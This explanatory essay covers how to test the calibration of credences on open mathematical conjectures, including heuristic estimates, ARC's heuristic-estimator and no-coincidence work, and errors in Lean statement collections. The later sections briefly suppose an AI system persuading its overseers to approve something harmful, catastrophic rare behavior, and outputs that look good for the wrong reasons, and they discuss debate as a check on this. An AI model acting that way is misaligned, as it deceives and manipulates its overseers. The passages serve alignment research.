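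Repairing incoherent credences guarantees a small gain. A theorem of Predd and colleagues, which Kato and Dragonevskiy both use, shows that moving credences to the nearest coherent ones lowers their total squared error whatever the truth is. In the example with planar graphs, replacing 0.70 and 0.60 with 0.65 and 0.65 lowers it by at least 0.005. The guarantee covers only the total, so the error on one of the claims can still rise. Kato shows that the ECE can also rise even as the total squared error falls.

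### Borrowing calibration from a weaker model

Two predictors can contradict each other even if each is coherent. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such contradictions to correct a strong but overconfident model with a weaker but better-calibrated one.

In their example, the strong model gives 10% to half of the cases and 70% to the other half, an average of 40%. The weak model gives 50% to every case. If the weak model is calibrated, half of the cases come true, so the strong model's average is too low. The smallest correction that removes the contradiction raises the strong model's two answers to 20% and 80%. This lowers its expected Brier score by 0.01 for every set of outcomes under which the weak model is calibrated, and it preserves the strong model's distinction between the two groups. They prove that, in general, a guaranteed improvement exists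 exactly when no set of outcomes would make both models calibrated.

They tested the method on multiple-choice questions. The weak models were "base" language models, trained only to predict text, and the strong ones were versions of the same models with further training to follow instructions. That training usually makes a model more accurate but overconfident. On the MMLU-Redux benchmark, the ECE changed as follows:

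| Model family | Base model | Instruction-trained model | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 |

Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The correction itself used no answers, but the evidence for trusting the base models came from questions with known answers. For open conjectures, the method therefore still needs an exchangeability assumption, but about the weak model instead of the strong one. If the weak model gives conjectures an average probability of 50% and only 30% of them are true, the correction will pull the strong model towards 50%. Kong and colleagues show that the guaranteed gain shrinks as the weak model's calibration error grows, and nobody knows that error for the target claims.

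A simple reference may still be easier to defend than a complicated predictor. One could take the base rate from a class of resolved conjectures, assign it to every new conjecture, and check whether the strong model's average prediction is compatible with it. This test is coarse, and its reliability depends on the choice of class.

### When the relation is itself hard to see

Consistency checks on election or sports forecasts rely on obvious logical relations, but in mathematics, recognising that two claims are equivalent may take a research paper. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a certain upper limit on the sum of the divisors of every whole number above 5,040. Before then, a mathematician could reasonably have assigned the two claims quite different probabilities.

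A predictor that respected every logical relation between claims would already have to know all the answers, as with the digits of π. The logical induction criterion is less demanding because it counts only the profits of efficient traders. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, likewise considers bets on unproven statements among traders with limited computing resources.

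Checking coherence is hard even if all the relations are explicit. Dragonevskiy notes that deciding whether a set of credences is fully coherent is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Checking all bets on at most, say, three claims is feasible. Dragonevskiy concludes that a bounded reasoner can be coherent only up to bets of some size. The hardness result doesn't quite support this, because it concerns checking an arbitrary set of credences. If the claims are all built from logically unrelated basic statements, a predictor can declare each basic statement true or false at random and work out the rest. This makes it fully coherent with very little computation, though it is hard to be both coherent and well informed.

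An evaluator can separate excusable gaps from real faults by also asking the predictor for its credence in the relation between two claims. If a predictor gives 0.90 to $A$, 0.50 to $B$ and 0.95 to "if $A$, then $B$", coherence requires its credence in $B$ to be at least 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. With $1 bets at the predictor's prices, a bettor who sells $A$ and the implication and buys $B$ is sure to gain at least 35 cents. The bound follows from elementary logic, so the difficulty of proving the implication is no excuse. If the predictor instead gives the implication 0.60, the three credences are coherent, and its only possible fault is failing to recognise the connection.

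Kato's bounds similarly remain valid when relations are missing. Leaving out an implication adds impossible worlds, which worsens the bettor's worst case and so lowers the bound. Including an implication that doesn't hold, however, can produce a positive bound for a perfectly calibrated predictor. Misstated conjectures make this a practical risk. If the "special case" covers the graph with a single vertex and the general conjecture excludes it, the general conjecture no longer implies the special case, and a predictor that noticed would be right to give the special case a lower credence. For tests on conjectures, the evaluator should therefore use only relations with a machine-checked proof, and could present that proof along with the claims. This would separate real inconsistencies, which remain after the predictor has read the proof, from differences that disappear because they came from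 not knowing the relation.

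## Comparing credences with heuristic estimates

Consistency checks can expose a contradiction, but they can't distinguish a well-informed predictor from one that is coherent but wrong. For some unresolved claims, mathematicians can calculate a probability without consulting the predictor. They treat the unknown quantities as random unless they know a reason not to, and work out how likely the claim would then be. An evaluator can compare this probability with the predictor's credence.

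### The chance of another Fermat prime

The Fermat numbers are $F_n = 2^{2^n}+1$. The first five (3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537) are prime. Leonhard Euler showed in 1732 that $F_5$ is 641 × 6,700,417, and mathematicians have since shown that $F_6$ to $F_{32}$ are composite. *Expect at most one billionth of a new Fermat Prime!* (Boklan and Conway, 2016) lists the first undecided case as $F_{33}$, which has about 2.6 billion digits.

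Near a large number $x$, about one whole number in $\ln x$ is prime. If $F_n$ were an ordinary number of its size, its chance of being prime would therefore be about $1/(2^n\ln 2)$. Adding these chances from $n=33$ onwards gives the expected number of new Fermat primes:

$$\sum_{n\ge 33}\frac{1}{2^n\ln 2}=\frac{1}{2^{32}\ln 2}\approx 3.4\times10^{-10}.$$

But Fermat numbers aren't ordinary. Édouard Lucas proved in 1891 that every prime factor of $F_n$ leaves remainder 1 on division by $2^{n+2}$, so $F_{33}$ has no prime factor below about 34 billion. Numbers without small factors are more likely to be prime, and correcting for this alone raises the total to about $1.5\times10^{-8}$. Another effect pulls the other way, because primes of Lucas's form seem to divide Fermat numbers much more often than they divide ordinary numbers. Boklan and Conway find that the two effects nearly cancel. Their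 chance for each $F_n$ is at most about $4/2^n$, which adds up to

$$\sum_{n\ge 33}\frac{4}{2^n}=\frac{1}{2^{30}}\approx 9.3\times10^{-10}.$$

The probability that a new Fermat prime exists can't exceed the expected number of new ones, so the estimate for the claim "65,537 is the largest Fermat prime" is above 0.999999999.

It would be unreasonable, though, to demand a credence of 0.999999999 from a predictor. The calculation assumes the generalized Riemann hypothesis. It also assumes that the sequence containing $F_n$ behaves like almost all sequences of a certain kind, unless there is a good reason why it should not. Suppose an evaluator sees a 2% chance that the argument misses something important, and thinks the claim would in that case be as likely false as true. The evaluator should then expect a credence of about 0.99. A predictor that gives 0.6 would have to put the chance of such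 an oversight at 80%, and the evaluator can ask it to identify the oversight.

The known cases barely test the estimate, because Boklan and Conway's formula gives at most 0.25 expected primes between $F_5$ and $F_{32}$, and there were none. The uncorrected version predicts too few primes among the earliest cases. *An Amazing Prime Heuristic* (2021) sums it over all Fermat numbers and gets $2/\ln 2$, or about 2.9, although five Fermat primes are known.

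### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, isolate the step that such arguments have in common. If nothing is known about how two quantities $X$ and $Y$ are related, estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[XY]\approx\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

For events, this means multiplying their probabilities. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$, and so is the number two above it, so there should be about $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs of twin primes up to $N$. This grows without limit. Treating the pairs as independent of one another then gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1. (Known corrections raise the count by about 30%, mainly because $x+2$ is odd whenever $x$ is.)

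The same steps give the same answer for pairs $x$ and $x+1$, but that answer is wrong because one of the two is always even. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish uncertainty due to *chance* from uncertainty due to *defeasibility*, the possibility that someone will notice a connection that overturns the estimate. The probability of 1 covers only chance. They say that such estimates "need not be calibrated", so an evaluator who wants a credence has to add an allowance for defeasibility, like the 2% above.

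They would like to turn this reasoning into an algorithm. A *heuristic estimator* is an efficient program that takes a precisely defined quantity $X$ and a set $\Pi$ of arguments about it, and returns a best guess $\mathbb{G}(X\mid\Pi)$. It resembles a program that checks proofs, except that it always gives an answer and may revise it when it receives another argument. For a claim, $X$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The paper asks for six properties:

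| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Constants | $\mathbb{G}(c\mid\Pi)=c$ |
| Linearity | The estimate of $aX+bY$ is $a$ times the estimate of $X$ plus $b$ times that of $Y$ |
| Respect for proofs | For any proof that $X\ge0$, some argument keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever else is in $\Pi$ |
| Irrelevant arguments | Adding one changes nothing |
| Repetition and order | Neither changes the estimate |
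| Presumption of independence | $\mathbb{G}(XY\mid\Pi)=\mathbb{G}(X\mid\Pi)\,\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi)$ if $\Pi$ gives no reason to think $X$ and $Y$ are related |

The authors knew of no estimator with all six properties. Assuming independence can give a wrong estimate even for a tiny logical circuit. In one of their examples, which has three input bits, treating every gate as independent gives a 47% chance that the output is 1. The true chance is 25%, and the estimate is wrong because two gates share an input.

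A heuristic estimate is deliberately not required to improve with every valid argument. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each +1 or −1 and nothing else is known about them, so the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that $A=1$ moves the estimate to 1. If $B$ and $C$ are both −1, the sum is −1, and the proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who picks arguments to mislead can usually succeed, so an evaluator shouldn't rely only on arguments supplied by the predictor or by the people promoting an alignment scheme.

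### Small revisions and a reversal

Fermat's last theorem says that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers for $n>2$. Pretending not to know the answer, Christiano and colleagues estimate the chance of a solution for $n=4$ and revise it as they notice more:

| Consideration | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|
| Fourth powers treated as random | 2.8% |
| No solution has 6 as the larger of $a$ and $b$ | 2.3% |
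| Multiples of a solution are also solutions, so only those without a common factor count | 1.4% |
| Fourth powers and sums of two both crowd towards the low end of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave only remainders 0 and 1 on division by 5 | 2.2% |

None of these changes the verdict, and checking a modest number of further cases takes the chance of no solution to 99.99%.

For $n=3$, the first estimate is that a solution almost certainly exists, with about three expected up to a million. A search finds none, which is suspicious but not decisive, since it would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The explanation is an identity that turns any solution into a larger one. More careful work shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none. The estimated probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0. An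 evaluator who compared a predictor with the first estimate would have marked a correct credence as a serious error.

The heuristic can also be more accurate than a great mathematician's judgement. Euler conjectured in 1769 that $a^4+b^4+c^4=d^4$ has no solutions either, but the heuristic predicts infinitely many, thinly spread. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988. The smallest solution has $d=422{,}481$.

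### Cramér's primes and Maier's theorem

In 1936 Harald Cramér proposed modelling the primes as a random set that includes each whole number $n \ge 3$ independently with probability $1/\ln n$. A statement that holds for almost every such set is then probably true of the primes. An interval of length $y$ near $x$ should contain about $y/\ln x$ primes. In the random set, the ratio of the actual count to the expected count tends to 1 whenever $y$ grows faster than $(\ln x)^2$.

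Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that the real primes behave differently. As Banks, Ford and Tao (2019), in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models*, state the theorem, for every fixed $A>1$,

$$\liminf_{x\to\infty}\frac{\pi(x+(\ln x)^A)-\pi(x)}{(\ln x)^{A-1}}<1<\limsup_{x\to\infty}\frac{\pi(x+(\ln x)^A)-\pi(x)}{(\ln x)^{A-1}},$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$. However far one goes, some intervals have too many primes and others too few, by a proportion that doesn't shrink to nothing.

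The cause is the same as for $x$ and $x+1$. Cramér's random set is as likely to include an even number or a multiple of 3 as any other number of similar size, but no prime above 3 is either of these. In some short intervals, unusually many or few numbers have no small prime factors. Andrew Granville repaired the model by removing the multiples of small primes and then choosing at random from the remaining numbers, with a higher probability to compensate. The repaired model reproduces Maier's result.

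How much this undermines a credence depends on the claim. *Faster enumeration of primes* (2026) describes the deviations Maier constructed as extremely small, but adds that they should perhaps reduce confidence in the model. *Small scale distribution of linear patterns of primes* (2023) notes that, given the Riemann hypothesis, Cramér's model is right for intervals longer than about $\sqrt{x}$. The hypothesis also implies that almost all shorter intervals behave as the model predicts. On that basis, a predictor can trust the model for a typical interval, but a conjecture about *every* interval also covers the exceptions.

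Computation wouldn't necessarily have revealed the flaw. Cramér's model implies that the largest gap between primes up to $x$ is about $(\ln x)^2$, and Granville's implies that it is at least about 1.1229 times that. Up to $10^{18}$, leaving aside the first few primes, the largest ratio of a gap to $(\ln x)^2$ found is 0.9206, which is closer to the prediction of Cramér's model, despite its known defect. An evaluator should still revise the estimate, because the reason for the correction (primes avoid multiples of small primes) is certain, while the largest gaps may approach their eventual size very slowly.

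### The Mertens conjecture

Numerical support can be even more misleading. Let $\mu(n)$ be 0 if the square of a prime divides $n$, and otherwise +1 if $n$ has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Let $M(x)$ be the sum of $\mu(n)$ for $n$ up to $x$. Franz Mertens computed $M(x)$ by hand up to 10,000 and conjectured in 1897 that $|M(x)|<\sqrt{x}$ for all $x>1$. *Practical Computations of the Mertens Function* (2026) recounts that Robert von Sterneck extended the tables and conjectured that, once $x$ passes 200, $|M(x)|$ always stays below half of $\sqrt{x}$. That stricter limit fails near $x=7.76$ billion.

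Mertens's own bound is false, although it has held in every direct check. Hurst (2016), in *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*, computed $M(x)$ for every $x$ up to $10^{16}$ and found no counterexample. Odlyzko and te Riele had disproved the bound by showing that $M(x)/\sqrt{x}$ exceeds 1.06 for some $x$, without identifying one, and Hurst raised this to 1.826. Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, proved that the first counterexample lies below about $e^{1.96\times10^{19}}$, whereas Hurst's search ended at about $e^{37}$. Even a check up to $10^{80}$ seems infeasible, according to *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025).

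A random model correctly predicts that the conjecture is false. If the signs were coin flips, the sum would repeatedly reach a size of about $\sqrt{2n\ln\ln n}$, which eventually exceeds $\sqrt{n}$. *Randomness of Mobius coefficents and brownian motion* (2021) points out that the disproof should therefore have surprised nobody. A predictor that gave the conjecture 95% because of trillions of confirmed cases would have ignored a good reason for doubt.

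But the coin-flip model is also flawed, because its sums vary much more than the real one. About 61% of the values of $\mu$ are nonzero, so a random sum would be outside Mertens's bound about 20% of the time at any given large $n$. It would have only about a 3% chance of being inside the bound at all sixteen powers of ten up to $10^{16}$, and a lower chance if the numbers in between were checked too. The model was therefore right about the conjecture but missed some structure. An evaluator who noticed this should have kept the verdict but trusted it less, and certainly should not have used the model to predict where the bound would fail.

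Predictions of that kind have been far off even with better models. Tadej Kotnik and Jan van de Lune extrapolated from the peaks of $M(x)/\sqrt{x}$ and conjectured that the first counterexample would be near $e^{5.15\times10^{23}}$. Kim and Nguyen's upper bound implies that this exponent is at least 26,000 times too large.

### From conjectures to neural networks

Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote their paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. ARC wants heuristic estimates because a neural network might behave catastrophically so rarely that no feasible number of test runs would reveal the behavior.

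Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, added the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Take the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101},\sqrt{102},\dots,\sqrt{120}$. With no digits computed, the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The first digit turns out to be 5, which moves it to 90.5, and after all twenty it is 78. Before computing anything, the estimator's best guess of its own later estimate should still be 90. In general, for a smaller set of arguments $\Pi'$ contained in $\Pi$,

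$$\mathbb{G}\big(\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi)\mid\Pi'\big)=\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi').$$

This requirement corresponds to the rule that credences shouldn't drift predictably. An estimator could satisfy it by treating questions about its own output as a special case, so the paper also considers requiring that its average error be zero over a known distribution of problems. For one natural problem, computing a linear estimator that meets such requirements is #P-hard, which almost certainly rules out a fast general method.

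In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. Given a short explanation of a network's structure, a "mechanistic" estimator should predict the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the idea is that the estimator never assumes unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. If a structural argument gives an average of 0 and a hundred test inputs all produce 1, the estimator should revise its estimate only for those hundred inputs, instead of concluding that the average is 1. ARC reported methods that match sampling for several random problems, including estimating the chance that a random logical formula is true.

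The main result of 2026 is a method for estimating the average output of simple networks with random weights without running them. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) present it in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates approximately how each layer changes it. They prove that it needs less computation than sampling by a factor of the network's width, for sufficiently wide networks of fixed depth and small enough target errors. In tests on networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, its squared error was in some cases less than a hundredth of sampling's for the same computation. Its advantage grew for rarer events.

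Trained networks are much harder, because training creates structure that breaks presumptions of independence. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes earlier tests on language models with one to four layers. Methods that examined the model's internals beat naive sampling but lost to the best methods that didn't use them. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it. ARC is betting that when a heuristic argument fails, a better argument explains the failure. This idea is related to the computational no-coincidence conjecture. In *returning to arc*, Paul Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, gives the most ambitious version of the programme about a 10% chance of success.

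None of this provides a program that takes a conjecture and returns a trustworthy probability, so for now an evaluator has to construct each estimate by hand.

### Using the estimates to test a predictor

A heuristic estimate lets the evaluator examine a predictor's reasons as well as its credence. If someone shows that $F_{33}$ is composite, Boklan and Conway's bound on the expected number of new Fermat primes halves. The evaluator can ask the predictor to suppose that $F_{33}$ is composite and check whether its credence in a new Fermat prime falls. The evaluator can also present claims for which the obvious heuristic fails, such as that infinitely many $x$ make $x$, $x+2$ and $x+4$ all prime. Multiplying probabilities as if the three were independent gives this claim a probability of 1, but one of the three is always a multiple of 3, so the only example is 3, 5, 7. A predictor that gives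 the claim 0.99 has applied the heuristic without looking for structure.

Claims with estimates well away from 0 and 1 make better tests than the Fermat primes, where the allowance for the heuristic being wrong is much larger than the calculated chance. Suppose an evaluator generates 1,000 equations, searches each for solutions up to some limit, and calculates the expected number $\lambda$ of solutions beyond it. If the possible solutions are roughly independent, the chance of at least one is $1-e^{-\lambda}$, or 30% for $\lambda=0.36$. If a predictor's credences average 60% on equations whose estimates average 30%, either the predictor is using information that the estimates leave out or its credences are much too high. Extending the search would settle some of the equations and help to show which explanation is right.

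Agreement between a credence and a heuristic estimate is weaker evidence, because the predictor may have learned the same heuristic from the same papers. In 1980, a predictor trained on the mathematical literature and an evaluator using Cramér's model would have agreed about primes in short intervals, and both would have been wrong. Testing on new families of equations makes it less likely that the predictor is repeating a published estimate, but doesn't make it less likely that it shares a mistaken assumption with the evaluator.

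The size of the allowance for defeasibility is an empirical question. One could estimate it by counting how often heuristic verdicts on resolved conjectures were wrong, but that requires the exchangeability assumption again, this time about heuristics. Christiano, Neyman and Xu planned to judge estimators on a private test set of heuristic arguments that experts would be surprised to see overturned. This would measure agreement with experts, not how often the experts' heuristics fail.

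The method also needs something to count. The same authors took a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for over 75% of the sample, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously. Number theory suits the method unusually well because many of its conjectures concern long lists of numbers, each with a calculable chance of being a counterexample. There is no such list for the claim that no fast algorithm can construct misleading arguments. One can count the algorithms of a given length, but nobody knows each one's chance of succeeding, and algorithms that exploit the same weakness would succeed or fail together.

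## From informal alignment claims to the statements that are scored

All the tests so far need a precise statement, because a prover can't refute a vague worry and a heuristic estimate needs something to count. But the developers of an alignment scheme usually start from a worry, such as that an AI system could persuade its overseers to approve something harmful. The *formalization gap* is the difference between such an informal claim and the precise statement that an evaluator scores in its place. Because of this gap, a predictor's credences in the precise statements can be perfectly calibrated and still be a poor guide to whether the informal claims are true.

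Turning a worry into something a computer can check takes three steps, and each can go wrong. The first is to turn the worry into a mathematical claim. In the example of misleading arguments, the overseer becomes a judge with limited computing time and the AI system becomes a fast algorithm. The claim leaves out that real overseers also get tired and trust a confident tone. Sometimes nobody manages this first step. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would like to detect when a network's output looks good for the wrong reasons, but it concedes that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture, so there is nothing to score yet.

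Next, someone has to turn the mathematical claim into an exact statement by deciding what "fast" means and whether the claim covers every question or only most of them. A careless choice can make the statement trivial. For example, if the statement fixes one judge and one question, and a misleading argument exists, an algorithm that prints that argument refutes the statement. Such a refutation doesn't show whether an AI system could find misleading arguments for new questions.

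Vaught's conjecture in logic, for example, concerns how many essentially different countable structures can satisfy a given theory. One version is that the number is either countable or as large as the set of real numbers. This version follows from the continuum hypothesis, which is that no size lies between those two. The usual axioms cannot refute the continuum hypothesis, so they cannot refute this version either. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, left the conjecture out for this reason.

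The last step is to write the exact statement in code for a proof checker such as Lean. Lean has conventions that differ from ordinary mathematics, as Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) explain in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*. For the natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0 in Lean, and so is 2/0. A formula that is correct on paper can therefore become false in code, or true only because of these conventions.

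### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes with unusual candor how a research group turned a hope into an exact statement. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there ought to be an explanation, even if nobody could prove it.

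A trained neural network also has a surprising property, because it does far better on its training data than a random network would. ARC hopes that structure inside the network explains this, and that such explanations can help predict rare catastrophic behavior. Researchers disagree about this intuition, and ARC found such an informal claim hard to argue about, so in 2023 it formulated a conjecture.

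The conjecture concerns *reversible circuits*, in which one can recover the inputs of every logic gate from its outputs. Let $C$ be a reversible circuit that turns $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits. It has property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time algorithm $V$, the verifier, that takes a circuit $C$ and an advice string $\pi$ and satisfies two conditions:

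1. If $C$ has property $P$, then $V(C,\pi)=1$ for some $\pi$ whose length is polynomial in the size of $C$.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such $\pi$ exists.

ARC suggests one way to define a "random" circuit. The circuit has $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates, with random wiring, and each gate is picked at random from the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

To see why $P$ would be a coincidence, suppose the circuit behaves like a random permutation. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and each has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of producing an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is about

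$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n=20$, this is roughly 1 in $2^{1{,}500{,}000}$. There are at most about $2^{231{,}000}$ circuits of the suggested shape, so chance alone should not produce any with property $P$. Yet some circuits have it, such as one that flips every bit and so turns final zeros into ones. The idea behind the conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some such structure, and that a short string is enough to identify it.

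The verifier is like a proof checker that also accepts arguments weaker than a proof. By a similar calculation, a circuit that leaves its first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the others has about a 37% chance of having property $P$. ARC thinks that pointing out the untouched bits should be enough for $V$ to accept, even though most such circuits lack the property. But $V$ must not accept many random circuits. An accepted $\pi$ would thus be a kind of heuristic argument, and $V$ would be a step towards the heuristic estimators that ARC wants.

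### How the statement and the hope can come apart

The conjecture could be true while the hope fails, because $V$ might use a trick that has nothing to do with structure. Earlier versions of the conjecture had this problem. One concerned random graphs with far more triangles than expected. In the LessWrong discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, an ARC researcher reports that it turned out to be true for a relatively uninteresting reason, because the setting was too simple.

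ARC then considered ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input. A verifier can handle these without any advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Many deep random circuits also give the same output for every input, so a circuit that always outputs 1 is not surprising. Reversible circuits seem to avoid both problems, but ARC accepts that another verifier might trivialise the current version too.

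Even a verifier that does rely on structure might not help, because the conjecture is only that a suitable $\pi$ exists, not that anyone can find it. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that a fast observer learns nothing from the code beyond what the program does. A circuit scrambled this way might have a short explanation that nobody could compute. The Alignment Research Center plans to avoid this problem by watching structure form during training, but the conjecture doesn't cover that.

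The hope could also hold even if the conjecture were refuted. The first condition covers every circuit with property $P$, including contrived ones that no training process would produce. If an infinite family of these had no short explanations, the conjecture would be false, but every trained network might still have a short explanation. ARC also allows that the conjecture may be misstated, and considers it more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons than false for such reasons.

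With 100% in place of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that if every "yes" answer to a type of question has a short proof that is quick to check, then so does every "no" answer. ARC, like most complexity theorists, believes that claim is false. In the LessWrong discussion, the ARC researcher calls 99% a somewhat lazy choice and suspects that "all but an exponentially small fraction" would also work. The researcher adds that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false even at 99%.

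The conjecture may also never be scored. ARC thinks that if it is true, it is probably independent of the usual axioms, because no proof could rule out a circuit that has property $P$ by sheer luck. If ARC is right, the conjecture can be resolved only by refuting it, so a test on resolved conjectures would include it only if it were false. Unlike with Goldbach's conjecture, independence wouldn't show that the no-coincidence conjecture is true, because no single counterexample can refute it. A refutation has to rule out every possible verifier.

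### A theorem about debate

In AI safety via debate, by contrast, the formal statement is already a theorem. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In their theorem, the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm.

In a debate over a claim of the form "there is a move $x_1$ such that for every reply $x_2$ there is a move $x_3$, and so on, such that the result passes a quick check", one debater chooses the moves that are supposed to exist, the other chooses the replies, and the judge carries out only the final check. The first debater can always win if the claim is true, and the second can if it is false, so with perfect play the judge reaches the right verdict on every question of this form. These are the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, and they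 probably include many that the judge could never answer alone.

A predictor should give this theorem a credence of nearly 1. But developers want to know whether debate would keep real AI systems honest, and that depends on whether the theorem's assumptions hold in practice. Perfect play may require far more computation than any debater has, so a debater defending the truth might be unable to find the flaw in a long, misleading argument. Human judges also make mistakes, and there may be no quick check that settles a question such as whether a plan is harmful.

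Many theoretical results about alignment are in the same position. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) derives upper and lower bounds on how hard it is for AI agents to align with human preferences, but the bounds hold within a game-theoretic model. Adding such theorems to a calibration test would show whether a predictor can recognize a valid proof, but not whether it can judge how well the game-theoretic model fits real systems.

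### From one credence to the other

Write $F$ for the formal statement and $I$ for the informal claim. The law of total probability links the credences in them:

$$P(I)=P(I\mid F)\,P(F)+P(I\mid \neg F)\,\big(1-P(F)\big).$$

Suppose a predictor assigns the scored statement a probability of 0.9. It assigns the informal claim a probability of 0.6 if the statement is true and 0.2 if it is false. The informal claim's probability is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.56. A developer who took 0.9 as the probability of the informal claim would be overconfident by 34 percentage points, even if the predictor were perfectly calibrated.

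In this example, the credence in the informal claim is more sensitive to $P(I\mid F)$, which is 0.6, than to the credence in the statement. Lowering $P(I\mid F)$ by 0.1 lowers the credence in the informal claim by 0.09, while lowering the credence in the statement by 0.1 lowers it by 0.04. Resolving the statement would still leave the informal claim at 0.6 if the statement is true or 0.2 if it is false. For the debate theorem, $P(F)$ is practically 1, so the credence in the informal claim is practically $P(I\mid F)$.

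For the no-coincidence conjecture, 0.6 might be generous. Even if the conjecture is true, the hope depends on three more things: networks trained on real data must also have explanations, finding those explanations must be feasible with the resources available, and the explanations must help predict catastrophic behavior. If each of these has an 84% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 59%.

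The reason why a statement is true can matter as much as whether it is true. Here is one way to divide up the example:

| Outcome | Probability | Chance that the informal claim is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement true because of structure | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Statement true because of a trick | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Statement false | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.56 again. If someone proves the statement with a trick, the predictor's 0.9 scores well. But the credence in the informal claim should drop from 0.56 to 0.2, just as it would after a refutation.

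Checking the 0.6 and the 0.2 against outcomes would require a large set of informal claims with known answers, paired with formal statements, and no such set exists for alignment.

### Errors in formal collections

There is much better evidence about the step from statement to code, since anyone can compare the two. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes an open collection, led by Google DeepMind researchers, of 7,559 Lean statements, of which 1,642 are open research conjectures. Contributors have corrected 291 unfaithful statements:

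| Type of error | Example | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | a misplaced bracket | 9 |
| Meaning of Lean's terms | an overlooked case at zero | 103 |
| Misrepresentation | a missing condition | 140 |
| Unstated convention | the source means "for large enough $N$" but leaves it out | 23 |
| Reporting | a detail changed as later texts repeated the problem | 15 |
| Mathematical error in the source | the original problem was not as intended | 1 |

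The first three types, which arise in the translation into Lean, make up 87% of the total. But the table counts only errors that somebody caught, and translation errors are the easiest for a Lean expert to correct, so errors in the source may well be more common than the table suggests. The table also leaves out the step from a worry to a mathematical claim, because the collection starts from problems that are already mathematical.

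An audit of 100 statements from the collection, all either solved problems or simpler supporting statements, found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven had changed slightly without becoming easier, four were unprovable as stated, and three were weaker than intended. The four unprovable statements matter most for calibration because they would count against a predictor that had judged the intended claims correctly, especially if it was nearly certain of them.

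Older collections can be much worse. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 problems. The set dates from 2021, and *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) reports that researchers were still finding new errors in April 2025.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 10,318 statements from 13 versions of five collections and found 398 defects that a machine could certify. The resulting 4% is not an error rate, because the versions overlap, half of the defects are improper axioms in a single collection, and the checkers can't test whether a statement means what its author intended.

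Back-translation is meant to catch errors of meaning. A language model is given only the Lean code and translates it into ordinary language, and a person or another model compares the result with the original. This can expose a missing condition, but a model that recognizes a famous problem may write down the familiar version instead of the one in the code.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested a more direct check, in which a model sees both versions and looks for a particular type of error. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the cases it flagged contained the error. These figures imply that it flagged about half of the cases where the error was absent. The check can help experts decide what to read first, but it can't replace them.

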